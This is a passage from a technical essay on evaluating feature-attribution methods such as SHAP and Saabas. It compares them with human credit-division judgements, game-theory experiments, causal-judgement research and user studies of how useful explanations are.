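Here $h_i$ is the consensus credit for feature $i$ and $\phi_i$ is the method's attribution. The sum runs over fever, cough and headache, and a perfect score is zero.

For example, take the patient with both symptoms under AND, whose score is 10. The comparison starts from a background of people without symptoms, whose score is 0. If we reveal the fever first, the score rises from 0 to 2, and the cough then takes it from 2 to 10. If we reveal the cough first, the numbers swap. The headache changes nothing wherever it comes in the order. The Shapley values are therefore:

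- fever: ½(2 + 8) = 5
- cough: ½(8 + 2) = 5
- headache: 0

These equal the consensus, so the distance is 0. A method that uses only the first order gives 2/8/0, so its distance is |5 − 2| + |5 − 8| + |0 − 0| = 6. It gives the cough 3 points that should go to the fever, and each point counts twice because the fever has too few and the cough has too many.

This score depends on the size of the attributions, unlike the tests that rank features and then hide them. An explanation of 500/500/0 correctly treats the two symptoms equally and ignores the headache, but its distance from the consensus is 990. The same distance also means different things in different scenarios, because there are more points to misplace when the patient's score is high. An explanation that gives every feature zero is 10 points from the consensus for the AND patient with both symptoms, 2 points for the AND patient with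 only a cough, and 0 points for a patient with neither.

The twelve distances are separate metrics that aren't counted among the 21 in the preprint or the 15 in the journal version, so they didn't affect TreeExplainer's overall rank in either. *experiments.py* also lists them separately and runs them only on single decision trees.

### Why the background has to be healthy

People in the third study divided the whole sickness score, not its difference from an average. The methods divide the same total only if their base value is 0, so to make the comparison fair, Lundberg and colleagues used a healthy population with independent features as the background.

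A mixed population would have given very different attributions. SHAP's documentation includes a notebook, *Understanding Tree SHAP for Simple Models*, that works through AND, OR and XOR trees with outputs of 0 or 1 and data in which half of the examples have each feature. In the AND tree, the average output is 0.25. An example with both features has an output of 1, and each feature gets half of the difference from the average, or 0.375. An example with neither feature has an output of 0, and each gets −0.125. The negative values make sense because the absence of a feature lowers the output compared with the average example, but few people would attribute a sickness score of zero to the absence of a fever.

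The attributions for the notebook's XOR tree are even stranger. An example with both features and an example with neither get −0.25 for each feature, because each example has an output of 0 and the average output is 0.5.

We can do the same calculation for the study's four models, assuming that half of the background population has a fever and, independently, half has a cough. The table gives the distance between the exact Shapley values and the human consensus.

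| Model | Average score | Neither symptom | Cough only | Fever and cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| OR | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| XOR | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| SUM | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With this background, exact Shapley values would differ from the consensus in all twelve scenarios, even for SUM, where the features don't interact. For the SUM patient with a cough and no fever, the Shapley values would be −1 for fever and 1 for cough, whereas people answered 0 and 2.

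The study's designers chose the healthy background to fit the participants' task, which had a natural starting point of zero. Using a method that starts elsewhere would mean answering a different question. The study therefore compares people's explanations with Shapley values for that background only. In the 2018 study, the base value of 20 came from a mixed population, and participants learned it before they divided the points.

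### How the methods scored

According to Lundberg and colleagues, all the methods based on Shapley values agreed with the consensus in all twelve scenarios, while Saabas differed significantly from it in several of the nonlinear ones. They plot the results for the patient with both symptoms under AND, OR and XOR, with these distances:

| Method | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
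| TreeExplainer, interventional | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TreeExplainer, path dependent | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sampling SHAP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Saabas | 5.99 | 5.99 | 11.98 |
| Gain | 9.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| Mean absolute TreeExplainer | 9.90 | 9.88 | 3.94 |
| Random | 13.87 | 10.78 | 8.56 |

The first four methods all estimate the same Shapley values, so their agreement with people is closer to one result than to four independent ones. Their results differ slightly because they calculate these values differently. Sampling SHAP draws random orders, which rarely split exactly evenly. If 51% of its orders revealed the fever first under AND, it would give 4.94 and 5.06, a distance of 0.12.

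Kernel SHAP is exact here, although it did much worse than TreeExplainer on the kidney data. Three features give only eight possible subsets to keep, so 1,000 samples can easily include them all. Replacing hidden features with their means is also harmless, because the means in a healthy population describe a person without symptoms.

Saabas considers the symptoms in only one order, which determines its distances from the consensus. Under AND, it gives one symptom 2 points and the other 8, as calculated above, for a distance of 6. Under OR, the first symptom raises the score from 0 to 8 and the second raises it to 10, so they get 8 and 2 points, and the distance is again 6. Under XOR, the first symptom raises the score to 8 and the second lowers it to 4, so they get 8 and −4 points. The consensus gives each symptom 2 points, so the distance is 6 + 6 = 12.

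The reported figures are slightly below 6 and 12 because the background must include a few examples with symptoms for the tree to learn from. We would get all three Saabas distances, and the 0.02 for path-dependent TreeExplainer, if one training example in 1,000 had a fever and one in 1,000 had a cough.

Saabas does worst on XOR, where its explanation is further from the consensus than random numbers are, and three times as far as an explanation that gives every feature zero. Its explanation has some basis, since adding the second symptom does lower the score by 4 points. But which symptom it assigns that drop to depends only on the tree's layout.

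The two global measures fail because their numbers are too small. Gain's distances are exactly 1 below the patient's score in each case. This happens when its importances add up to 1, almost however it divides that 1 between fever and cough, so these distances are little evidence of whether Gain shares credit sensibly. The averaged TreeExplainer values are even smaller, totaling roughly 0.1 under AND, probably because nearly everyone in the average was healthy. Both measures would do much better if the score compared each symptom's share of the total instead of its points.

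By the same arithmetic, Saabas should match the consensus, apart from tiny errors, in the other nine scenarios. There is no credit to divide when a patient has no symptoms, and a cough gets all the credit in any order when it is the only symptom. Under SUM, each symptom adds 2 points whether it comes first or second. Saabas and the Shapley values therefore differ only for the patient with both symptoms under AND, OR and XOR, and the most common human answer in all three scenarios was the equal split.

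## How far do people's judgements agree with Shapley values?

A much simpler rule than the Shapley value also matches the human consensus in all twelve sickness-score scenarios. This rule divides the score equally among the symptoms that the patient has and the model uses. In four scenarios the patient has no such symptom, and the score is 0. In four others only the cough counts, so it gets all the points. In the last four the fever and the cough contribute equally, so each gets half.

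The simple rule works because three properties are enough to determine all twelve answers. Local accuracy sets the total. Missingness gives zero to the headache and to any symptom the patient doesn't have. Symmetry gives equal credit to two symptoms that play the same role. Any method with these properties gets a perfect score, however it divides credit between unequal features. Consistency, which Saabas lacks and which much of the argument for Shapley values is based on, makes no difference here.

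The scenarios can therefore reveal when a method treats interchangeable features differently, as Saabas does. But no patient has two active symptoms of different strength, so the scenarios can't show that people divide credit the way Shapley values do.

### A scenario that would separate the rules

Suppose a fever adds 2 points, a cough adds 6, and having both adds another 4. A patient with both symptoms scores 12. If we reveal the fever first, it gets 2 points and the cough gets 10. If we reveal the cough first, each gets 6. The Shapley values are the averages, 4 for the fever and 8 for the cough.

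| Rule | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 4 | 8 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 |
| In proportion to each symptom's score on its own | 3 | 9 |
| Saabas, if the tree asks about fever first | 2 | 10 |
| Saabas, if the tree asks about cough first | 6 | 6 |

If most people divided the 12 points equally, Saabas could match their answers exactly while Shapley values differed from them by 4 points in total, which would be the opposite of the published result.

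Even this scenario can't distinguish the Shapley value from another simple rule, which gives each symptom what it adds on its own and then splits the rest equally. Under that rule, the fever gets 2 + 2 = 4 and the cough gets 6 + 2 = 8. The rule and the Shapley value always agree when there are two active features, so an experiment needs at least three to tell them apart.

The earlier 2018 study and the 2017 sickness puzzle also used two symptoms that contributed equally. Among the earlier studies, only the 2017 story about three men sharing $5 has unequal contributors. An equal split between the two men who contributed would give them $2.50 each, while their Shapley values are $3 and $2.

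### How firm is the consensus?

The most common answer, which Lundberg and colleagues used as the consensus, can easily change from one small sample to another. In the 2018 study, 12 people chose 30/30 and 8 chose 40/20. If the public were evenly divided between those two answers, a gap at least that large would appear in about half of all samples of 20 people.

The same 33 people also judged all twelve scenarios. Someone who settled on equal shares at the start could use that rule throughout, so the twelve matches are not independent evidence.

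The wording of the task may also have encouraged equal shares. Asking people to allocate blame for a score suggests dividing a fixed total into positive parts. Under the XOR model, a patient with only a cough scores 8, and a patient with both a cough and a fever scores 4. Most people would probably divide the blame for those 4 points into 2 and 2. If they were asked instead how the fever changed this patient's score, they might say that the fever lowered it by 4. Both answers are correct, but only the equal split resembles the Shapley values for a healthy background.

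The agreement also depends on that healthy background, since a mixed population would have broken it in all twelve scenarios.

Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Boxes with a SMILE*, reran the 2017 sickness comparison to test their own method, SMILE. It is a variant of LIME that compares clusters of points around the input and around each altered copy, instead of single points. The model used fever and cough but not a third symptom, congestion. SHAP and SMILE gave positive credit to fever and cough and none to congestion, in line with the human answers. LIME gave all three symptoms negative attributions, although the one for congestion was small.

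This rerun is a useful check on the methods, but it does little to replicate the human result. Aslansefat and colleagues describe no new participants and adapted their figure from the 2017 paper, so the human answers appear to be the original ones. The rerun also weakens the case that human agreement favours Shapley values in particular, since SMILE's attributions agreed with people's answers even though SMILE does not compute Shapley values.

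### Dividing money among musicians

Economists have asked people similar questions about unequal contributors. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, De Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked people to divide money among three others. The dividers' own pay didn't depend on the division, so they had no reason to favour anyone.

In one version, three musicians can earn $900 as a trio. As duos, the first and second can earn $800, the first and third $600, and the second and third $400. None can perform alone. The table shows the average answer from 85 people.

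| | Musician 1 | Musician 2 | Musician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Average answer | $374 | $296 | $231 |
| Shapley values | $400 | $300 | $200 |

The average fell between equal shares and the Shapley values, as it did in the other unequal games. De Clippel and Rozen summarise its position with a weight that is 0 for equal shares and 1 for Shapley values. For the musicians, the weight was 0.61.

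Two other groups divided smaller sums among real participants, who had received baskets of imaginary objects that were worth money only in combination. One group of recipients earned the objects in a quiz, and the other got them at random. The weight was 0.37 in both cases, so earning the objects apparently made no difference, but the more realistic story about musicians moved people's answers much closer to the Shapley values.

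An average can hide very different individual answers. In one game, two recipients could earn $60 together and the third added nothing to any group, so the Shapley values are $30, $30 and $0. In an earlier version of the paper, de Clippel and Rozen (2013) report that 41% of the people in the quiz version split the money equally, 35% gave the third recipient nothing, and about 16% chose something in between, usually $10 for the third. The third recipient got $11.34 on average, which reflects few people's view.

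The result would depend heavily on the rule for finding a consensus. The most common answer was an equal split, so the TreeExplainer study's rule would make $20 each the "ground truth". The Shapley values would then differ from it by a total of $40 (10 + 10 + 20).

### When people can also earn something alone

None of de Clippel and Rozen's recipients could earn anything alone. D'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, removed that restriction and got results much further from Shapley values. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers, as the SHAP studies did, and told them about three characters who earn gold in an online video game. After excluding careless answers, they had 75 people who each divided the gold in 11 games and another 74 who each did so in 17.

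Three of the games have the same Shapley values but get there in different ways:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Bob alone, or Charlie alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice with either of the others | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Bob with Charlie | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| All three | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Shapley values** | 30/15/15 | 30/15/15 | 30/15/15 |
| **Own earnings plus an equal share of the rest** | 40/10/10 | 30/15/15 | 20/20/20 |

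In Game 1, Alice adds 40 if she joins first, 50 if she joins one other person, and nothing if she joins last, because Bob and Charlie already earn 60 together. Each case covers two of the six possible orders, so her Shapley value is 30.

Someone who reasoned in this way would give the same answer in all three games, but the participants' divisions were most unequal in Game 1, where Alice's advantage comes from what she earns alone, and most equal in Game 3, where it comes only from the pairs. In Game 1, 14 of the 75 gave answers close to 40/10/10, but only 3 did so in Game 2. The simple rule in the last row of the table predicts the direction of this change, although it doesn't explain everyone's answers, since at least 25 people divided the gold equally in every game.

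The second experiment included games in which a person's earnings when working alone were a poor guide to their overall contribution. In one game, Alice earns 2 pieces alone and the others earn nothing. Alice and Bob earn 40 together, Alice and Charlie 10, Bob and Charlie 12, and all three earn 60. Bob's slightly better partnership with Charlie offsets Alice's 2 pieces, so the Shapley values are 25 for Alice, 25 for Bob and 10 for Charlie. Yet most answers fell between equal shares and giving everything to Alice. The people who gave these answers put more weight on Alice's tiny advantage when working alone than on the large difference between Bob's and Charlie's value to a team.

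D'Eon and Larson tested whether a mixture of equal shares and Shapley values could describe these answers, as it had in de Clippel and Rozen's study. For each game, they measured the main direction in which people's answers departed from equal shares. This direction was compatible with a move towards the Shapley values in only three games. In those three, ranking the players by what each earned alone gave the same order as ranking them by Shapley value.

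They then tried a broader family of formulas, which can weigh single people and pairs differently. Even when they allowed a total error of 10 pieces out of 60, these formulas could describe only about 40% of the participants, most of whom had divided the gold equally every time.

### Which properties do people's answers have?

The same answers can test the properties behind Shapley values one at a time, except for local accuracy, because the form required people to hand out all the gold. In the first experiment, 87% of the relevant divisions satisfied symmetry, giving equal amounts to players with equal roles.

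Only 11% of the relevant divisions satisfied the "null player" requirement, that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. This requirement is the same idea as missingness. People often gave a player who added nothing 5, 10 or 15 pieces, or a full equal share of 20.

They also violated additivity, which requires each player's reward in a combined game to equal the sum of their rewards in the separate games. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie earn 20, 5 and 5 gold pieces alone in one game and 25, 10 and 10 in another, while every larger group earns the same in both. Each person earns 5 more alone in the second game, but the 60 they share doesn't change, so additivity requires the same rewards in both games. People's rewards matched in only 58% of such comparisons, and most of the matches came from people who always divided the gold equally.

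Dividing the gold in proportion to what each person earns alone violates additivity. Alice, Bob and Charlie would then get 40, 10 and 10 in the first game and about 33, 13 and 13 in the second. Some participants may have reasoned like this, though the test doesn't identify the rule they used.

These answers also conflict with consistency, which requires a player to get the same reward in two games if they make the same contributions in both. A player who adds nothing makes the same contributions, all zero, as in a game where no group earns anything. In that game there is nothing to share, so if we treat the players alike, each gets zero. The player who adds nothing must therefore get zero in the original game too.

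People did follow weaker versions of the idea. In 89% of divisions in the first experiment and 96% in the second, any player who contributed at least as much as another to every group also received at least as much. When the amount Bob earned on his own rose from 10 to 40 and nothing else changed, 73 of 75 people gave him at least as much as before. People's answers therefore follow a recognisable pattern, but many divisions besides the Shapley values also fit it.

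People who stand to gain from the division also pay players who contribute nothing. In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) had groups of three negotiate over money by online chat. A player who added no value received about a fifth of the total on average. They found many equal splits and little evidence that the Shapley value predicted the amounts.

### Is sharing money like explaining a model?

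Some of these results probably don't carry over to model explanations. People dividing money usually paid the player who added nothing, but in all twelve scenarios of the TreeExplainer study, the most common answer gave the unused headache no share of the sickness score. The obvious reason for the difference is fairness between people, since a person might deserve something for taking part and a headache doesn't.

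Custom also affects people's judgements. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants said that players of such video games usually share their winnings equally, whatever each contributed. D'Eon and Larson suggest that a merger between companies, or a division of losses, might produce more calculated answers. The higher weight on Shapley values for the musicians also suggests that the story affects the answer.

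An attribution can also be negative, but participants in these experiments couldn't assign a negative share of the money, so they couldn't charge Bob for making the team worse.

Fairness is a less convincing explanation for the extra weight on what each person earns alone, because giving Alice more than Bob when they contribute equally overall doesn't make the division more equal. The extra weight looks more like a shortcut, because the amount a person earns alone is easy to see, while an average over six orders is hard to work out. People could use the same shortcut for features. To test this, researchers could turn Game 1 into a sickness score in which a fever alone gives 40 points, a cough or a headache alone gives 10, and any two or all three give 60. Participants who split the score of 60 into 40 for the fever and 10 each for the cough and headache would be favouring effects in isolation,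 while a 30/15/15 split would agree with the Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee used the 2017 money puzzle as evidence about explanations, but it was a problem about dividing rewards, like the later reward experiments. If fairness is a reason to set aside those experiments, it is also a reason to give the puzzle less weight.

### Unusual causes get more credit, or less

Psychologists have studied which of several events people say caused an outcome, a question closer to explanation. The answer depends on what normally happens and on the rule linking the events to the outcome.

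*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem if only assistants are allowed to take pens, but are less inclined to say so if both are allowed. Both acts were necessary in either case, so a rule based only on how the acts combine would treat the two people alike.

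Another experiment varied how likely an event was. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins only if the coin comes up heads and the dice total is high enough. Both happen, so Alex wins. The total has to be more than 2 in one version, which is almost certain, and more than 11 in the other, which is very unlikely. People gave the coin less credit when the successful roll was unlikely. But when either the coin or the dice would have been enough to win, the difficulty of the roll didn't affect the coin's credit.

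Shapley values can reproduce part of this pattern if the background reflects the odds. Let $p$ be the probability of heads and $q$ the probability of a successful roll, and count a win as 1. The coin's Shapley value is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)(1+q) \ \text{ if both are needed,} \qquad \tfrac12(1-p)(1-q) \ \text{ if either is enough.}$$

Icard and colleagues propose a different measure, which assumes that people imagine alternatives in proportion to how normal they are. With probability $1-p$, a person imagines that the coin came up tails and checks whether Alex would still have won with the actual roll. With probability $p$, they imagine heads, let the dice vary, and check whether Alex would win. The coin's strength as a cause is $(1-p)+pq$ if both are needed and $p$ if either is enough. The table compares the two measures.

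| To win, Alex needs | Total must be more than | Shapley: coin | Shapley: dice | Icard measure: coin | Icard measure: dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Both | 11 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Either | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Either | 11 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

When Alex needs both the roll and the coin, the two measures give effects in the same direction. When the roll is unlikely, it gets more credit and the coin gets less, as in people's answers.

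When either the coin or the dice roll is enough on its own, the measures differ. The Shapley value for the coin rises from 0.01 to 0.24 as the roll becomes harder, but people's judgements of the coin stayed the same. For the dice, the Shapley value also rises, whereas Icard's measure falls from 0.97 to 0.03. In two experiments testing this prediction, Icard and colleagues found that people give an unusual cause less credit when another cause would have been enough.

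Shapley values can also miss a finer pattern when both causes are needed. Knobe, Icard and colleagues later asked 1,008 people about two agents whose actions were both necessary for an outcome. People gave an agent more credit for the outcome if that agent broke a rule, and the increase was larger if the other agent had broken a rule too. Suppose a permitted act has a probability of 0.9 and a forbidden one 0.1. With Icard's measure, breaking a rule raises an agent's credit by 0.08 if the other agent follows the rules and by 0.72 if the other agent breaks one. With Shapley values, the increases are 0.76 and 0.44, so the larger increase comes when the other agent follows the rules, which is the opposite of people's judgements.

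Treating rule-breaking as improbable is an assumption, and perhaps no background dataset can represent people's sense of what is normal. Icard and colleagues cite a version of the pen story in which assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors weren't allowed to but always did. People still tended to say that the professor caused the problem. A background based on actual behaviour would make the assistant's act the unusual one and give it more credit.

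Quillien and Lucas (2023) give another account of how people choose causes. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, they propose that people imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what happened, then pick the factor whose presence correlates most strongly with the outcome across those alternatives. LIME works in a rather similar way, yet it was the method whose attributions differed from people's in the 2017 sickness comparison. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a new model of how people reason about counterfactuals, which did as well as the leading models, though all of them had failings.

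Participants in these experiments judge how far each event caused an outcome, so their answers don't have to add up to a particular total. Some researchers also think that participants interpret the question as one about blame, which would explain why breaking a rule affects their answers so much. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the results to attributions, although the TreeExplainer study also used the language of blame.

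The sickness-score scenarios cannot show these effects, because the background contains almost no fevers or coughs and both symptoms are equally unusual. Researchers could tell participants in a new study that 90% of a clinic's patients have a cough and 10% have a fever. For a patient with both symptoms under the AND model, Shapley values with that background give the fever 6.9 points and the cough 0.5. The results on causes suggest that people would also blame the fever more, but they might equally give each symptom 5 points if they saw the task as dividing up a score of 10.

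## Does agreement with people show that an explanation is correct or useful?

People can agree with an explanation that misidentifies what a model relied on. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays. The hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable machine that prints a small mark in the corner of each image, and the model learns to rely on that mark. One explanation of a positive result highlights a cloudy patch in the lung, and doctors like it because they would look there too. But erasing the patch leaves the prediction unchanged, while erasing the mark reverses it. The correct explanation would highlight the corner, even though most doctors would find that absurd.

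Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausible explanations, like the lung explanation, with faithful ones, like the corner explanation. They give the example of a program that learns from human-written explanations to write a text for each prediction. The program learns to write what people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that the text describes how the model reached its prediction. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences. Such an explanation would also lead the hospital to keep using a model that may fail on any other scanner.

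A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as a goal of whoever gives the explanation. People explain things to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade. The paper concludes that making AI explanations more plausible is an ethical issue, since an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model is right.

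### Judging the model or judging the disease

The studies with fever and cough partly avoid this problem because the participants knew the model's rule, so they were judging the model rather than the disease. A headache is a believable sign of sickness, but it received no credit in the consensus because the models didn't use it. When features interact, however, people still have to rely on their own sense of a reasonable way to split the credit.

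Comparisons with human annotations lack this protection. Annotators draw a box around an object in a photograph, or underline the words that justify a label, without knowing anything about the model. If doctors drew a box around the cloudy patch, a localisation metric would give the false explanation a perfect score and the correct one zero.

A high score can therefore mean that the explanations are faithful and the model uses the same evidence as people do, or that the explanations are unfaithful and merely look sensible. However, if other tests have already shown that a method is faithful, poor agreement with annotations is useful because it suggests that the model relies on something it shouldn't, such as the scanner's mark.

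### Do Shapley values answer the questions people ask?

Even a faithful explanation may answer the wrong question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that this often happens with Shapley values. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, but Shapley values compare the output with a base value, which may be a result that nobody gets. In Model A, for example, the attributions explain why a patient scored 80 rather than 20, although no patient scores 20. Comparing the patient with a healthy person avoids this problem, but someone has to choose which healthy person to use.

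Other people want to know what to change. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, and the average output is 0, so $x$ gets an attribution of 2. That person might think a higher $x$ would raise the score further, but 2 is the highest possible score, and moving to $x = 2$ would lower it to 1.

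Interactions cause a similar problem. If a model multiplies independent features that each average 0, the features all get equal attributions whatever their values. If two features have values 10 and 1, the output is 10 and each gets 5. Yet adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 1, and adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

An auditor may also get different answers depending on which features are on the list. Suppose the hospital's data for Model A include a second record of each patient's cough. With conditional Shapley values, the attributions for a patient with both symptoms change as follows:

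| | Fever | First cough record | Second cough record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cough record | 30 | 30 | – |
| Two cough records | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The patient's score hasn't changed, but cough's total has fallen from 30 to 26.7. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits could differ in this way if only one of them included a duplicate of a sensitive feature. Marginal values would stay at 30 and 30 if the model didn't use the second record.

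One of Kumar and colleagues' objections seems weaker. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. When the beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, which is necessary, over either mutation. Kumar and colleagues say this preference conflicts with dividing the credit. But if the baseline is a beetle with none of the three causes, the Shapley values are ⅔ for the temperature and ⅙ for each mutation, so the temperature also gets the most credit.

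They cite more worrying evidence about how people use attributions. In one study, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In another, company managers immediately called a model useful because some of its top features matched their business intuitions. The managers were judging the model by whether its explanation seemed plausible, as the doctors might with the lung explanation.

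### The same attributions for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the problem with using attributions as advice is general. Their result covers methods that are complete (another term for locally accurate) and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means, roughly, that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The result also requires a moderately rich class of models, in which a model can change its behaviour in one region without changing it everywhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

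A small example shows why these conditions cause trouble. Two models predict a risk score from five equally common levels of blood pressure, with straight lines between the levels:

| Blood pressure level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Model Q | 10 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

Both models give a patient at level 3 a score of 50, and both average 40, so SHAP gives blood pressure an attribution of 10 in each. With level 1 as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 40 in each. But moving the patient down to level 2 lowers the score by 20 in Model P and raises it by 20 in Model Q. Anyone using only the attribution to predict whether the score will rise or fall must give the same answer for both models, so they will be right about just one, which is no better than chance.

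The same construction works with many features. If a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, SHAP compares each curve's height at the input with its average height, and neither height determines the curve's slope there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how a model behaves near an input. They extend this result to finding spurious features and to advising people how to get a different outcome.

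This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that trained models often differ as P and Q do, or that attributions are useless for every model. If we know that a model is linear, a positive SHAP attribution for an above-average blood pressure means that the risk rises with blood pressure. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that lack one of the two properties, such as plain gradients, which are 20 for Model P and −20 for Model Q.

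The theorem also doesn't imply that the attributions are wrong. Blood pressure does account for the 10-point difference between this patient and the average. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a doctor could enter a lower blood pressure to see how the prediction changes.

### Can heatmaps help people spot mistakes?

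Experiments can test whether explanations help people in practice. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people to judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most groups also saw something else. Two groups saw heatmaps from attribution methods, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. A third group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. A fourth group saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

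About half of the participants judged everyday ImageNet photographs, and the others judged dog breeds. A third of the images had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to fool the classifier. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
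|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps appear more useful on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy for the usual mix of easy and hard images. The classifier alone, accepting any label above a confidence threshold, was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw its confidence reached 84.8%, and a heatmap raised this to 88.8%. But people beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 points with each of the three kinds of heatmap, including one that did not depend on the classifier. The benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the main object rather than explaining the prediction.

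On unaltered dog photographs, people who saw heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone, which was right 81.1% of the time. Most of the participants weren't dog experts, so they couldn't identify the breed from a heatmap that highlighted the dog's head. The results don't apply directly to SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which Nguyen and colleagues dropped after a pilot study because the heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

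They also tested whether three automatic scores predicted people's accuracy. Each score measures how well a heatmap matches a box that people drew around the object. The correlations with accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and dataset. Matching human annotations was therefore a weak predictor of whether a heatmap helped.

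These correlations may understate the link. Nguyen and colleagues calculated them only for images that the classifier labelled correctly, so they can't show whether better-placed heatmaps help people catch errors. Some images also had as few as two viewers for each kind of heatmap, which makes the measures of accuracy noisy and pulls the correlations towards zero. The study didn't test deletion, insertion or other metrics that require running the model.

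### Explanations made of random numbers

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers explanations from two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and the correct answer was the one that did better on new listings from New York. Because even a meaningless chart might affect how people answer, the study also included a "placebo", a bar chart of random attributions.

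The ridge and lasso groups saw explanations taken directly from two kinds of linear model. The "sparse" data had eight more features than the "dense" data, mostly yes-or-no categories. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
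| Random placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |

The placebo charts contain no information about the models, yet people who saw them were right 60.2% of the time on sparse data. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people chose the model with the smaller displayed error. That strategy would have been right for six of the ten sparse comparisons and five of the ten dense ones, which closely matches the results. SHAP beat chance by almost 20 points on sparse data but beat the placebo by only 9.3, so a comparison with chance alone would have overstated how much its charts helped.

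That is still a substantial advantage. If the eight groups were about the same size, each percentage comes from roughly 1,000 answers, so a 9.3-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 3.1-point gap on dense data could easily be chance. Dinu and colleagues describe the benefit of attributions in their task as marginal, which is fair for the experiment as a whole but understates SHAP's result on sparse data. However, the experiment used only ten listings, and differences between them affected the results more than most of the other factors did, so the advantage might not carry over to other listings.

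### Are intuitive explanations more useful?

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) measured both agreement with people and usefulness in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. In alert processing, a person checks which of the cases flagged by a model are false alarms.

In the first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model was right that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered each of ten cases twice, first with only the model's confidence and the person's details, and then with a SHAP explanation added. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. A statistical test ruled out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction, which is evidence that SHAP had little effect. But some students may have stuck to their first answers, which would have hidden part of any benefit.

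The second experiment used a model that predicted whether pupils would pass mathematics. Twenty students first marked which facts about a pupil made a pass more or less likely. For most pupils, the model's prediction was correct and SHAP's explanation agreed strongly with the students' marks. Their task was closer to annotation than to the fever and cough studies, because they judged what affects grades without knowing the model's rule.

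Another 57 people then checked the model's predictions, with SHAP explanations for half of the cases. SHAP had no significant effect on their accuracy, and explanations that agreed more with intuition weren't significantly more helpful. This result is much less certain than the first one, because the estimated effect of SHAP ranged from halving the odds of a correct answer to multiplying them by 2.6. The experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

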